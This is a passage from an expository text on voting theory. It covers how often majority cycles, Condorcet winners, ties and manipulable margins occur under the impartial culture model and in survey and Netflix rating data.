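For a long time, researchers had too little data to know how often cycles occur in practice. Gehrlein (2006), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that cycles do not seem to be widespread, although they have clearly occurred in actual elections. According to Barbaro and Kurella, a 2014 review, the most recent before their own work, still described the question as far from settled, largely because reliable data were lacking. Their paper is the largest attempt so far to settle it for national elections.

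Barbaro and Kurella used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a set of surveys taken after national elections. Respondents rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties last. The data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, up to 2021.

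All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner. Of the 41 presidential elections, only Peru's in 2011 had a cycle instead. When the researchers applied weights to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the samples they drew.

To test whether the results depended on who happened to answer the survey, the researchers drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample had a cycle. The highest shares of samples with a cycle were about 18% for Peru's 2011 parliamentary election, again before weighting, and about 11% for Iceland's 2003 election. Many Icelandic respondents had rated parties equally, and when the researchers broke these ties by adding small random numbers to the ratings, Iceland's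 share fell to 2%.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows why cycles can be rare even when the contests are close. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, and with margins of 15 and 8 this looks like a small change. But only 50 respondents, about 5%, ranked GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last, which is the one ranking that contributes to both reversals. A left-wing voter is unlikely to put the party in the middle last. Under IC, one voter in six would have this ranking.

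In the same survey, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last of the three, compared with a third under IC, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences. Barbaro and Kurella likewise found that, across 249 elections, respondents gave lower ratings to parties farther from their own position on a left–right scale. This pattern makes some rankings much more common than others, which is usually enough to prevent a cycle, even though almost every possible ranking occurs in a large electorate.

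These results come from opinion surveys, not ballots, and nine parties is small compared with the number of candidates in many experiments. Barbaro and Kurella also list two earlier studies that each found a likely cycle in a national election, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016. Cycles can thus happen in national politics, but a rate near 9% for each set of three parties is far too high.

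A very different dataset leads to a similar conclusion. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, used about 100 million film ratings that Netflix had released for a public competition. They treated any three films as candidates and everyone who had given all three different ratings as voters. Triples with at least 350 such voters produced about 14 million three-candidate elections, and extending the triples gave another 11 million with four candidates. In each of the ten subsets of the four-candidate elections, at most 0.11% had a cycle that included all the candidates, and fewer than 0.4% had a cycle of any kind.

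Mattei and colleagues then measured how well several cultures fit these elections. An election with three candidates can be described by the shares of voters with each of the six possible rankings, and IC predicts 1/6 for each. The Euclidean distance between the actual shares and IC's predictions averaged between 0.29 and 0.34, depending on the subset of films. For comparison, an election in which one ranking has 44% of the ballots, another 16% and the other four 10% each is at a distance of 0.30. If voters chose at random, an election with 600 voters, close to the typical size in these data, would be at a distance of about 0.04.

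The best of the simple models was the "uniform culture", which is different from IC. It requires only that rankings with the same first choice be equally common, so that ABC is as common as ACB. IC is the special case in which every candidate also has the same share of first choices. The uniform culture's average distance from the data was between 0.16 and 0.18, but the researchers fitted it to each election separately, so it was bound to come at least as close as IC. The more informative results are that IC was far from the data and that even the best of these models left a substantial gap.

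Film ratings are an imperfect substitute for votes because people mostly agree that some films are better than others, and the method leaves out anyone who rated two of the three films equally. Mattei and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have made Condorcet winners more common. But they summarise earlier work by Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann that used one of the largest available collections of election data and also found little support for the standard cultures.

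### Using a model known to be false

Hardly anyone defends IC as a description of voters, and its critics conclude that researchers should replace it. Regenwetter et al. base their calculations on distributions inspired by surveys instead of theoretical ones chosen in advance. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2014) compared 14 voting rules on simulated elections, and they expect the resulting frequencies to be very close to those in actual elections. Most paradoxes and ties occurred less often under the Black and Nanson rules, which always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, than under the others. Plurality was among the three rules that tended to do worst.

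The philosophers Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski replied to such criticism in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory* (2007), arguing that an unrealistic assumption can have a reasonable methodological function even when we know how to describe reality better. On this view, a critic who wants to discredit a study that uses IC has to show both that IC is false and that its falsehood matters for the study's conclusion.

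Whether it matters that IC is unrealistic depends on the question. Suppose that two teams each write a program that finds the winners under the same committee rule, and test it on IC elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters. A difference in average running time reflects the programs and computers rather than the ballots, so it does not matter that no real committee votes at random. However, the test does not show which program would be faster on real ballots, because one of them might exploit patterns that IC elections lack. If the question is how often parliamentary elections have cycles, the answer depends directly on the assumed ballots, and survey evidence shows that IC gives the wrong answer. Some theorists defend IC even here as a worst case for cycles, but that claim needs its own proof.

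Boehmer and colleagues also accept that IC elections are unrealistic but largely agree with using the model as a common yardstick, mainly so that researchers can compare new results with earlier papers. They object to using it alone and "very strongly encourage" experimenters to add other models. Which models to add depends on the purpose. An experimenter who wants to cover as many kinds of election as possible might include single-peaked and other highly structured ballots, while one with a particular application in mind should look for models that produce elections similar to those in that application. For realistic ballots in general, they recommend recorded elections, models that represent voters and candidates as points in a space with several dimensions, the Mallows model with a parameter adjusted for the number of candidates, and the urn model with a small contagion parameter.

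## Condorcet winners when ballots are random

The best-known number about the impartial culture (IC) is Guilbaud's limit of 8.77% for majority cycles, which he published without a derivation. The limit can be derived almost entirely from the correlation of 1/3 between a voter's pairwise preferences. The same correlation leads to a formula for any number of candidates, which shows that Condorcet winners become rare when many candidates run.

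### Counting the cyclic profiles

With three candidates and an odd number of voters, no two candidates can tie head to head, so every election has either a Condorcet winner or a majority cycle. For three voters, Guilbaud counted 12 cyclic profiles out of 216. For five voters, 540 of the 6^5 = 7,776 profiles are cyclic, or 6.9%.

We can find the 540 by hand using a result about all cyclic profiles with an odd number of voters, which Embar and Zeilberger (2022) proved in *Counting Condorcet*. If the majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the profile contains at least one ballot each of ABC, BCA and CAB. The remaining ballots split into pairs of two kinds. Some are opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, which cancel out in all three contests. Others are two different rankings from among ABC, BCA and CAB. For example, ABC and BCA agree only that B is better than C, so they widen that one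 majority. There are three possible pairs of each kind, and each cyclic voting situation corresponds to exactly one selection of pairs.

With five voters, a profile that produces a given cycle consists of the three basic ballots and one pair. If the pair is a ranking and its reverse, one ranking occurs twice and three others once each, so the voters can cast these ballots in 5!/2! = 60 ways. If the pair is two different basic ballots, two rankings occur twice and one occurs once, which gives 5!/(2! · 2!) = 30 ways. There are three pairs of each kind, so 3 × 60 + 3 × 30 = 270 profiles produce the cycle, and another 270 produce the cycle in the opposite direction.

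The pairs also explain the 6.25% figure for the impartial anonymous culture (IAC). With 2k − 1 voters, 2 · C(k + 3, 5) of the C(2k + 4, 5) voting situations are cyclic, and this fraction tends to 1/16 as k grows.

For IC, Embar and Zeilberger found a recurrence that computes each count from the previous three, so a computer can handle very large electorates. The share of cyclic profiles is 7.5% with seven voters (21,000 out of 279,936), 8.731% with 199 and 8.774% with 19,999.

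### Deriving Guilbaud's limit

A, B and C form a cycle exactly when the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A all have the same sign. Each margin is the sum of the voters' independent +1 or −1 entries, so when n is large the three margins are approximately jointly normal, as are one candidate's margins over its rivals.

A voter's three entries always add up to +1 or −1. They can't add up to +3 or −3, because no consistent ranking puts A over B, B over C and C over A, or reverses all three. Any two entries therefore have a correlation of −1/3, as the table of six ballots in an earlier section implies.

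The next step is to find the probability that two of the margins have the same sign. Two jointly normal variables with mean 0, equal variances and correlation ρ can be treated as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two axes at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Both projections are positive in a wedge of angle π − θ and both are negative in the opposite wedge, so the signs agree with probability (π − θ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = −1/3, this is 0.3918.

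Now let c be the probability of a cycle and count the pairs of margins that agree in sign. In a cycle, all three pairs agree. Otherwise, exactly one pair does. The expected number of agreeing pairs is therefore 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, and it is also 3 × 0.3918. Solving for c gives

c = 1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) = 0.0877.

This is Guilbaud's expression in another form, and it gives a probability of 0.9123 that a Condorcet winner exists. If the margins were independent, the arcsine term would vanish and the probability of a cycle would be 1/4, the same as if a coin flip decided each majority result.

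Harrison-Trainor proved a more general version of this effect. For any number of candidates, the limiting normal distribution gives lower density to more cyclic sets of margins. He uses linear algebra to define how cyclic a set is.

Political scientists connected the problem with the normal distribution in 1968, but according to Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, nobody had given a rigorous proof for every number of candidates and for both odd and even numbers of voters. Their 2005 paper provided one. When the number of voters n is even, they also had to show that head-to-head ties become negligible, and they proved that the probability of a tie between two given candidates shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

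### More than three candidates

With four or more candidates, an election can have both a Condorcet winner and a majority cycle. In an example from a 1983 article by Gehrlein, three voters cast the ballots ABCD, ACDB and ADBC. A beats every other candidate, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The rest of this section is about whether a Condorcet winner exists, regardless of any cycle among the other candidates.

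To calculate the probability, we can give each voter a random number between 0 and 1 for every candidate and rank the candidates from the smallest number to the largest. If we hold fixed the numbers x_1, …, x_n that the voters gave to candidate A, voter i prefers A to any particular rival with probability 1 − x_i. A's expected vote in that contest is the sum of the terms 1 − x_i, and the variance is the sum of the terms x_i(1 − x_i), which is close to n/6 in a large electorate.

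Let Y be the amount by which A's expected vote exceeds n/2, divided by √(n/6). Y measures how popular A is in this election. A wins the contest with probability about Φ(Y), where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. Across elections, A's expected vote has mean n/2 and variance n/12, so Y is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance (n/12)/(n/6) = 1/2.

Once we fix A's numbers, A's contests against the m − 1 rivals are independent, so A wins them all with probability about Φ(Y)^(m−1). All m candidates have the same chance, and at most one can be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists tends to

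P(m) = m · E[Φ(Y)^(m−1)],

where E denotes the average over Y. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari give the same formula as an integral, which they obtain from the joint distribution of A's margins. The correlation of 1/3 is present here too. A's vote in one contest has variance n/4, and a third of that, n/12, comes from A's own numbers, which are the same in every contest A takes part in.

For three candidates, the formula gives 3/4 + (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) = 0.9123, as before. For four, it gives 1/2 + (3/π) · arcsin(1/3) = 0.8245. For five or more candidates, the published expressions contain integrals that must be evaluated numerically. The table shows values that Harrison-Trainor collected from earlier work.

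| Candidates | 3 voters | 7 voters | Limit for many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94444 | 0.92498 | 0.9123 |
| 4 | 0.88889 | 0.84997 | 0.8245 |
| 5 | 0.84000 | 0.78467 | 0.7487 |
| 6 | 0.79778 | 0.72908 | 0.6848 |
| 7 | 0.76120 | 0.68168 | 0.6308 |
| 8 | 0.72925 | 0.64090 | 0.5849 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.5455 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.5113 |

Going from three voters to a very large electorate lowers the probability that a Condorcet winner exists by about three percentage points with three candidates and about six with four. The number of candidates matters much more. With ten candidates and a large electorate, barely half of elections have one.

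For any odd number of voters, the probability that there is no Condorcet winner exactly doubles when the number of candidates rises from three to four. With three voters, it rises from 0.0556 to 0.1111. Robert May stated this result in the early 1970s, and it can be proved by counting cycles among groups of three candidates. Each group forms a cycle, and so has no Condorcet winner, with probability c. Four candidates contain four such groups, so the expected number of cyclic groups is 4c. There is one cyclic group if one candidate beats the other three and those three form a cycle, which has probability a. There is also one if a candidate loses to the other three and those three form a cycle. This has probability a too, because reversing every ballot turns one case into the other. If no candidate wins every contest and none loses every contest, which has probability h, there are exactly two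 cyclic groups. Then 2a + 2h = 4c. Only the last two cases have no Condorcet winner, so the probability of having none is a + h = 2c.

### Why the probability tends to zero

When ballots are random, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as more candidates run. The most popular candidate tends to be more popular in a larger field, but also has more rivals to beat, and the second effect is stronger.

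With 100 candidates and a very large electorate, the highest Y is typically about 1.8. A candidate with that value wins each contest with probability Φ(1.8) = 0.964, so it can expect to lose three or four of its 99 contests. An even chance of winning all 99 requires a Y of about 2.5, which some candidate reaches in only two or three elections out of 100. Candidates with a lower Y have smaller chances of winning every contest, and when these are included, the formula gives a probability of about 9% that a Condorcet winner exists.

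The highest Y grows only about as fast as √(ln m). The chance that the candidate with this Y loses a given contest shrinks roughly like 1/√m, while the number of contests grows like m. The candidate's expected number of defeats therefore grows roughly like √m.

May first proved the limit by a harder method. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari later proved it with a short argument that bounds P(m) by a constant times 1/√m. They also showed that P(m) falls with every additional candidate, which earlier researchers had only conjectured.

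### Large electorates, long lists of candidates, or both

The formula P(m) gives the limiting probability for a fixed number of candidates as the number of voters, n, grows. In *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025), Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues worked out how fast the true probability approaches this limit. They express the probability that a given candidate is the Condorcet winner as a constant, plus a term in 1/√n, plus an error of order 1/n. The 1/√n term is zero when n is odd and negative when n is even.

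With three candidates, a Condorcet winner exists with probability about 0.91 when there are 99 or 101 voters, but only about 0.8 when there are 100. An even number of voters allows head-to-head ties, and a candidate who ties one contest is not a Condorcet winner. An experiment with 100 voters will therefore produce fewer Condorcet winners than Guilbaud's limit suggests, even though cycles are no more common.

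The limit also depends on every pair being tied in expectation. Embar and Zeilberger point out that for independent voters and three candidates, the probability of a cycle tends to 0, 1/2 or 1 unless all three pairs are tied in expectation. If one ranking has probability 3/8 and the other five have 1/8 each, the probability of a cycle is 1.7% with 59 voters and 0.9% with 79, and it tends to 0. Even a slight shared preference makes cycles unlikely if there are enough voters.

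**A few voters and many candidates.** The opposite case is a small group choosing from a long list. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, uses the example of friends choosing among the rentals on holiday websites. Researchers conjectured around 1970 that the probability of a Condorcet winner also tends to 0 as the number of candidates grows. May proved this but found the rate only for three voters. Sauermann found it for every odd number of voters. For a fixed odd number n of voters and m candidates, the probability is approximately a constant times m^(−(n−1)/(n+1)).

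The case of three voters shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the voters gave A the numbers x, y and z, all of them small. A rival beats A by getting a smaller number from at least two of the voters, which happens with probability about xy + yz + zx. To beat about m rivals, A needs this sum to be no larger than about 1/m, so x, y and z should each be around 1/√m or less. One candidate gets such numbers with probability about (1/√m)³, and multiplying by m candidates gives a probability of about 1/√m that there is a Condorcet winner.

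With three voters and m candidates, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is about 2.78/√m (the exact constant is π^(3/2)/2). This approximation is poor when there are few candidates. With eight candidates it gives 0.98, while the true value is 0.73. With 10,000 candidates it gives about 0.028.

The exponent is −2/3 for five voters and −3/4 for seven, and it approaches −1 for large electorates. Sauermann's result is therefore consistent with P(m), which falls almost as fast as 1/m. With fewer voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly as candidates are added. With 100 candidates, a Condorcet winner exists in about a quarter of elections with three voters, compared with about 9% for a very large electorate.

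**Many voters and many candidates.** Neither limit settles what happens when both numbers grow, because the normal approximation could get worse as the number of candidates increases. Pittel proved that the probability still tends to 0 if n grows much faster than m^4. He showed that P(m) is at most of order √(log m) · log log m / m, and that the true probability differs from P(m) by at most order m²/√n.

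Readers of this paper need the current version, because an early one reached the opposite conclusion. Pittel thanks Élie de Panafieu for catching a consequential error in the original manuscript. The statement of the main theorem still gives the weight in the integral as e^(−y²/2), while the proof correctly uses e^(−y²)/√π, the density of a normal variable with variance 1/2. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner always exists, and of the two weights only the one in the proof gives a probability of 1.

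The condition on n requires far more than 10,000 voters for ten candidates and far more than 100 million for 100 candidates. Pittel asks whether it can be relaxed, and the table suggests that the approximation is useful with far fewer voters. With eight candidates, the probability of a Condorcet winner is 0.641 for seven voters and 0.585 in the limit. No theorem here covers 100 candidates and 100 voters, a common size in experiments. With 100 candidates and 101 voters, the probability is probably between the 9% for a very large electorate and the roughly 26% for three voters, since the published values fall steadily as odd electorates grow.

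Recent papers extend the results for many candidates beyond single winners. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it, so a Condorcet winner is a Smith set of size one. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) derives the probability of each fixed size as the number of candidates grows. *Winning in the Limit* (2026) studies the probability that a winning committee of a given size exists when there are many candidates.

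### How often voting rules elect the Condorcet winner

The Copeland rule always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, but plurality and Borda sometimes elect another candidate, so their Condorcet efficiency is below 100%.

Plurality and Borda are both *positional rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. Antiplurality is another. With three candidates it awards 1, 1 and 0 points, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate.

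Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, give figures for three candidates and a large IC electorate. Plurality elects the Condorcet winner in 69.1% of all elections. Since a Condorcet winner exists in only 91.2% of elections, plurality's Condorcet efficiency is 75.7%. Borda misses the Condorcet winner almost 10% of the time. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn had proved that no other positional rule does better, and a later proof extended Borda's advantage to any number of candidates and a wider class of models. Computer calculations indicate that Borda misses the Condorcet winner more often as the number of candidates rises.

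Merlin and colleagues then asked how often all positional rules agree. There are infinitely many such rules, but with three candidates it is enough to check plurality and antiplurality. Any positional rule is equivalent to a weighted mixture of these two, so a candidate who leads under both leads under all of them. The table divides all elections into five cases.

| Is there a Condorcet winner? | Positional rules | Share of elections |
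|---|---|---|
| Yes | All elect the Condorcet winner | 49.9% |
| Yes | All elect the same other candidate | 1.8% |
| Yes | Disagree among themselves | 39.5% |
| No | All elect the same candidate | 1.7% |
| No | Disagree among themselves | 7.1% |

The second row, 1.808% before rounding, was the new result. Merlin and colleagues calculated it by treating the probability as a volume, much as the derivation of Guilbaud's limit treated a probability as an angle. Six inequalities describe an election in which one candidate leads under both rules and another wins head to head. These inequalities cut out a piece of a sphere in five-dimensional space, and the probability is that piece's share of the sphere's surface.

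When there is a Condorcet winner and all positional rules agree, their common choice is the Condorcet winner 96.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, no choice of points would rescue the Condorcet winner. Condorcet himself constructed such an election, with 81 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Pierre, Paul, Jacques |
| 1 | Pierre, Jacques, Paul |
| 10 | Jacques, Pierre, Paul |
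| 29 | Paul, Pierre, Jacques |
| 10 | Paul, Jacques, Pierre |
| 1 | Jacques, Paul, Pierre |

Pierre beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jacques by 60 to 21, so Pierre is the Condorcet winner. But Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Pierre has 31 first places and 39 second places. Paul therefore scores higher under every positional rule that gives more points for a first place than for a second, and the two tie if the points are equal.

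Borda had claimed that his rule would always elect a candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, and this example refuted him. The IC calculation shows that such failures are rare even when voters have no opinions in common. Merlin and colleagues consider IC a rather extreme case and its efficiency figures low estimates. In the urn model, for instance, Condorcet efficiency rises as the contagion parameter increases and ballots become more alike.

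## Ties and narrow margins when ballots are random

Under the impartial culture (IC), every pair of candidates is tied in expectation, because each voter is equally likely to prefer either one. An exact tie occurs when two or more candidates finish with the same score in a drawn profile. A margin is narrow when one candidate wins outright but changing a small share of the ballots could have changed the result. As an IC electorate grows, exact ties become rare and the winner's lead shrinks as a share of the vote.

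In a race between two candidates with 100 voters, an exact tie needs 50 votes for each candidate, which has probability C(100, 50)/2^100 ≈ 0.0796. For a large even number n of voters, the probability is close to √(2/(πn)).

| Voters | Probability of an exact tie | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.96% | 8 votes |
| 10,000 | 0.80% | 80 votes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 798 votes |

When the electorate grows from 100 voters to 10,000, the likely margins cover about ten times as many values, so each value, including a tie, is about a tenth as likely. The average margin grows tenfold in votes but falls from 8% of the electorate to 0.8%.

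Exact ties are this common only because the candidates are tied in expectation. If each of 10,000 voters independently prefers A with probability 52% instead of 50%, the probability of a tie falls from about one in 125 to about one in 376,000, because it is multiplied by (4 × 0.52 × 0.48)^5000, or about 1/3,000.

### Every candidate wins equally often

Renaming the candidates does not change the probability of any IC profile. If the voting rule and the tie-break are both neutral, each of the m candidates therefore wins with probability 1/m. This holds for plurality and Borda, and would hold even for a rule that elected the candidate with the most last places. Checking that candidates win equally often in a simulation is a useful test of the program, but it does not measure the quality of the rule.

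Drawing lots among the tied candidates is a neutral tie-break. Electing the tied candidate whom the first voter ranks highest is also neutral, but it is not anonymous. Choosing the tied candidate who comes first in the alphabet or has the lowest index in a program's list is not neutral.

With two candidates and 100 voters, alphabetical tie-breaking gives A every tie, so A wins 54% of elections and B wins 46%. With three voters and three candidates, plurality produces a tie only if all three first choices differ, which happens in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, a probability of 2/9. Alphabetical tie-breaking then gives A 13/27 of the elections, or 48%, and B and C 7/27 each, or 26%.

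### A hundred voters and a hundred candidates

The effect is larger in elections with 100 voters and 100 candidates, a common size in experiments. Under plurality, each candidate gets one first place on average, and the number of first places approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The probability of exactly k first places is therefore about e^(−1)/k!. Multiplying by 100 candidates gives the expected number of candidates at each count:

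| First places | Expected number of candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.13 |
| 4 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.05 |

We can estimate how often candidates tie for the lead by treating the numbers of candidates with exactly three, four, five and so on first places as independent Poisson variables. No candidate has five or more first places in about 69% of elections, and at least two candidates have exactly four in about 45%, so the lead is tied at four in about 31%. Ties at three add about 15% and ties at five or more about 4%, so about half of all elections are tied.

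On average, 2.3 candidates share the lead. Under alphabetical tie-breaking, the first candidate wins whenever they are among the leaders, which happens in about 2.3% of elections. The last candidate wins only by leading alone, in about 0.5% of elections. With a neutral tie-break, each would win 1% of elections.

Antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places, is far worse. About 37 of the 100 candidates have no last places, so they all tie. The alphabetically first candidate is one of them in about 37% of elections, and therefore wins.

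Borda totals rarely tie for first place because they are spread over many more values. A candidate's score has mean 100 × 49.5 = 4,950 and standard deviation √(100 × 9,999/12), or about 289. Under a normal approximation, the winner finishes about 100 points ahead of the runner-up on average, and about 1% of elections end in a tie for first place.

Ties below first place are more common. Each of the 4,950 pairs of candidates has about a 0.1% chance of tying, so a Borda election of this size has almost five tied pairs on average. These ties matter if the experiment uses the scores to rank all the candidates or to elect a committee. Bringing the expected number of tied pairs below 0.05 would take more than 900,000 voters.

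### Comparing voting rules

Gillett (1978), in *Collective Choice*, a doctoral thesis, calculated exact probabilities of indecision for three procedures. For plurality and Borda, indecision means a tie for first place. For Condorcet's method, it means that no candidate beats all the others, whether because of a majority cycle or a head-to-head tie. These are the figures for three candidates under IC:

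| Voters | Plurality | Condorcet | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.2% | 5.6% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 22.2% | 55.6% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 37.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 20.6% | 49.1% | 15.1% |
| 19 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 33.1% | 8.7% |
| 99 | 6.8% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 6.8% | 20.3% | 4.1% |

The Condorcet figures are high for even numbers of voters because of head-to-head ties. In the other two columns, whether the number of voters is odd or even matters much less once the electorate is large.

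In small groups, the probability of a plurality tie rises and falls as voters are added. Five voters produce a tie if their first choices split 2–2–1, which happens in 90 of the 243 possible combinations. Four voters produce a tie only if they split 2–2–0, which happens in 18 of 81. Adding a fifth member to a committee of four therefore raises the probability of a tie from 22% to 37%, and adding a sixth lowers it to 21%.

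Plurality ties are generally more likely with more candidates. With 1,000 voters, Gillett puts the probability of a tie at 2.3% for three candidates, 3.2% for four and 4.0% for five. With 100 voters and three candidates, the probability is 6.8% under IC, but 0.1% if each voter has a 50% chance of ranking one particular candidate first and a 25% chance of ranking each of the others first.

A second voting rule can settle many of these elections. The economist Duncan Black proposed electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. With 19 voters, this leaves 1.9% of IC elections undecided, compared with 8.3% under Condorcet's method alone. With 20 voters, it leaves 6.9%, compared with 33.1%. Using plurality as a third resort reduces the undecided share to 0.5% with 19 voters and 2.3% with 20.

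### Rates for large electorates

Gillett's formulas covered few rules and mostly small numbers of candidates. In 2001, Thierry Marchant posed the open problem of how likely ties are under other rules. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, answered it for many of them, for a fixed number of candidates and a growing number of voters.

With n voters and any positional rule whose points are whole numbers, the probability that exactly k candidates tie for first place is either zero or of order n^(−(k−1)/2). It is zero when such a tie is impossible, as in a three-way tie in a three-candidate plurality election with 100 voters, since 100 is not divisible by 3. Otherwise, a k-way tie requires k − 1 equalities between scores, and each contributes a factor of order 1/√n.

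With 100 times as many voters, a two-way tie is about ten times rarer and a three-way tie about 100 times rarer. In a plurality election with three candidates, the probability of a three-way tie is about 0.83% with 99 voters and 0.0084% with 9,900. Xia suggests that legislators could use these probabilities to decide whether gaps in the law matter. For example, the Alabama code of 2019 requires the county sheriff to settle a tie between the two highest candidates by lot, but does not mention ties among three or more.

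The same rate of n^(−(k−1)/2) holds for several rules that are not positional:

- Under instant runoff voting and the Coombs rule, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places in each round, it holds except for some three-way ties among three candidates, which are impossible.
- It holds under maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best.
- It also holds under the Schulze rule, which compares chains of majorities.

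Ranked pairs follows a different pattern. The rule accepts head-to-head victories from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted, and elects the candidate with no accepted defeat. Its two-way ties become rarer at the usual rate of 1/√n. For ties among more candidates, Xia proved only upper and lower bounds. They show that if the election has enough candidates, ties among k ≥ 4 of them are more common than n^(−(k−1)/2) would imply.

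Copeland is the only rule Xia studied under which ties do not become rare as the electorate grows. It counts head-to-head victories and ignores their size, so adding voters does not spread the scores apart. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, a Copeland tie occurs whenever there is a majority cycle, because each candidate then has one win and one loss. The probability of such a tie tends to 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

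Copeland ties are even more common with four candidates. When n is odd, the six pairwise contests produce six wins, so if nobody wins all three of their contests, at least two candidates must win two each. A tie for first place therefore occurs exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and its probability tends to 17.5% as n grows.

Xia also simulated elections with four candidates, drawing 100,000 IC profiles for each number of voters n between 20 and 200. The share of tied profiles fell roughly as 1/√n for every rule tested except Copeland, for which it did not fall towards zero.

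The theoretical results extend to voters who follow different distributions. In Xia's model, an imaginary adversary chooses each voter's distribution from a permitted set, and the voters then draw their rankings independently. Every permitted distribution must give each ranking at least a fixed positive probability. If the uniform distribution is in the set, or is a mixture of distributions in it, the adversary can raise the probability of a tie under a positional rule to at most a constant multiple of its value under IC. If every mixture of the permitted distributions has a single clear winner, the probability of a tie falls exponentially with the number of voters.

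Among 307 PrefLib profiles of recorded elections, Xia found ties in 1.6% under Borda, 2.6% under Copeland, 4.6% under plurality, 7.5% under instant runoff and 31.3% under antiplurality. Copeland produces the most ties under IC with many voters, but it had the second-lowest rate here, probably because real profiles usually have a Condorcet winner. The antiplurality ties occurred mostly in profiles with more candidates than voters. When there are at least two more candidates than voters, a tie is certain because no voter ranks last at least two of the candidates.

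These percentages come from a mixed collection that includes many very small elections. Xia warns against treating them as estimates for presidential elections.

### Margins of order √n

An IC election with an outright winner is still usually close. In a plurality election with three candidates and 10,000 voters, each candidate gets an average of 3,333 first-place votes, with a standard deviation of about 47. The winner leads the runner-up by about 49 votes on average, or 0.5% of the electorate. With a million voters, the average lead is about 490 votes, or 0.05%.

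With n independent random ballots, the votes for the candidates almost cancel out, leaving a lead of order √n. If the candidates have different underlying levels of support, the lead instead grows in proportion to n. Misreading 25 of the winner's ballots as votes for the runner-up would reverse a lead of 49 votes.

Small margins also make it easy for a group of voters to manipulate the result, which means voting insincerely to elect someone they all prefer to the sincere winner. Suppose A leads B by 49 votes in the example with three candidates. About 1,667 voters rank the candidates CBA. If 50 of them vote for B instead of C, B beats A by one vote.

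Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, study the smallest group of voters that can manipulate an election, assuming that the other voters do not respond. They count a tie with the winner as success, since exact ties become negligible as the number of voters grows. They first write the search for the smallest group as an optimisation problem with a variable for every possible ranking, then simplify it in several steps.

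Each ranking has about n/m! supporters, while the group needs only about √n members. A large electorate therefore almost always has enough suitable voters, and the limit on their number can be dropped. The easiest candidate to help is then the runner-up, B, and the most useful recruits are voters who rank B immediately above the winner, A. The only remaining conditions are that B must catch up with A and must reach the average score of all the candidates.

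Under plurality, the smallest coalition is approximately A's lead in votes. Under Borda with three candidates, each recruit can close the gap by only one point, for example by changing CBA to BCA. The gap is larger too, about 85 points on average with 10,000 voters. Pritchard and Wilson's limit formulas give these average coalition sizes for 10,000 voters:

| Candidates | Plurality | Borda | One point for each of a voter's top half |
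|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 85 | 49 |
| 4 | 37 | 47 | 42 |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | 37 |
| 10 | 17 | 20 | 28 |

The last column is for k-approval, with k equal to half the number of candidates, rounded down. Multiplying the entries by √n/100 adapts the table to another large electorate of n voters. With a million voters, the coalitions would need to be ten times as large, but their share of the electorate would be a tenth of what it is in the table.

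Pritchard and Wilson compare whole probability distributions, not just averages. One rule *dominates* another if it is no easier to manipulate at any coalition size. Borda dominates plurality for any number of candidates. No positional rule dominates Borda with three or four candidates, but the top-half rule does with five or more.

Antiplurality behaves differently because some elections are immune to manipulation. Voters who prefer B to A do not rank B last, so they cannot reduce B's last places. The total number of last places is always n, so if B has more than the average share, n/m, some other candidate must have fewer than B however the coalition votes, and B cannot win.

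With three candidates, the runner-up is in this position in half of large IC elections. The advantage shrinks quickly as candidates are added and is barely noticeable with six. For every other positional rule, the probability that some coalition can manipulate the result tends to 1, although the probability that a single voter can do so tends to 0.

These results are for large electorates, and small ones can behave differently. In Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Impartial-culture asymptotics*, there is an example with eight voters:

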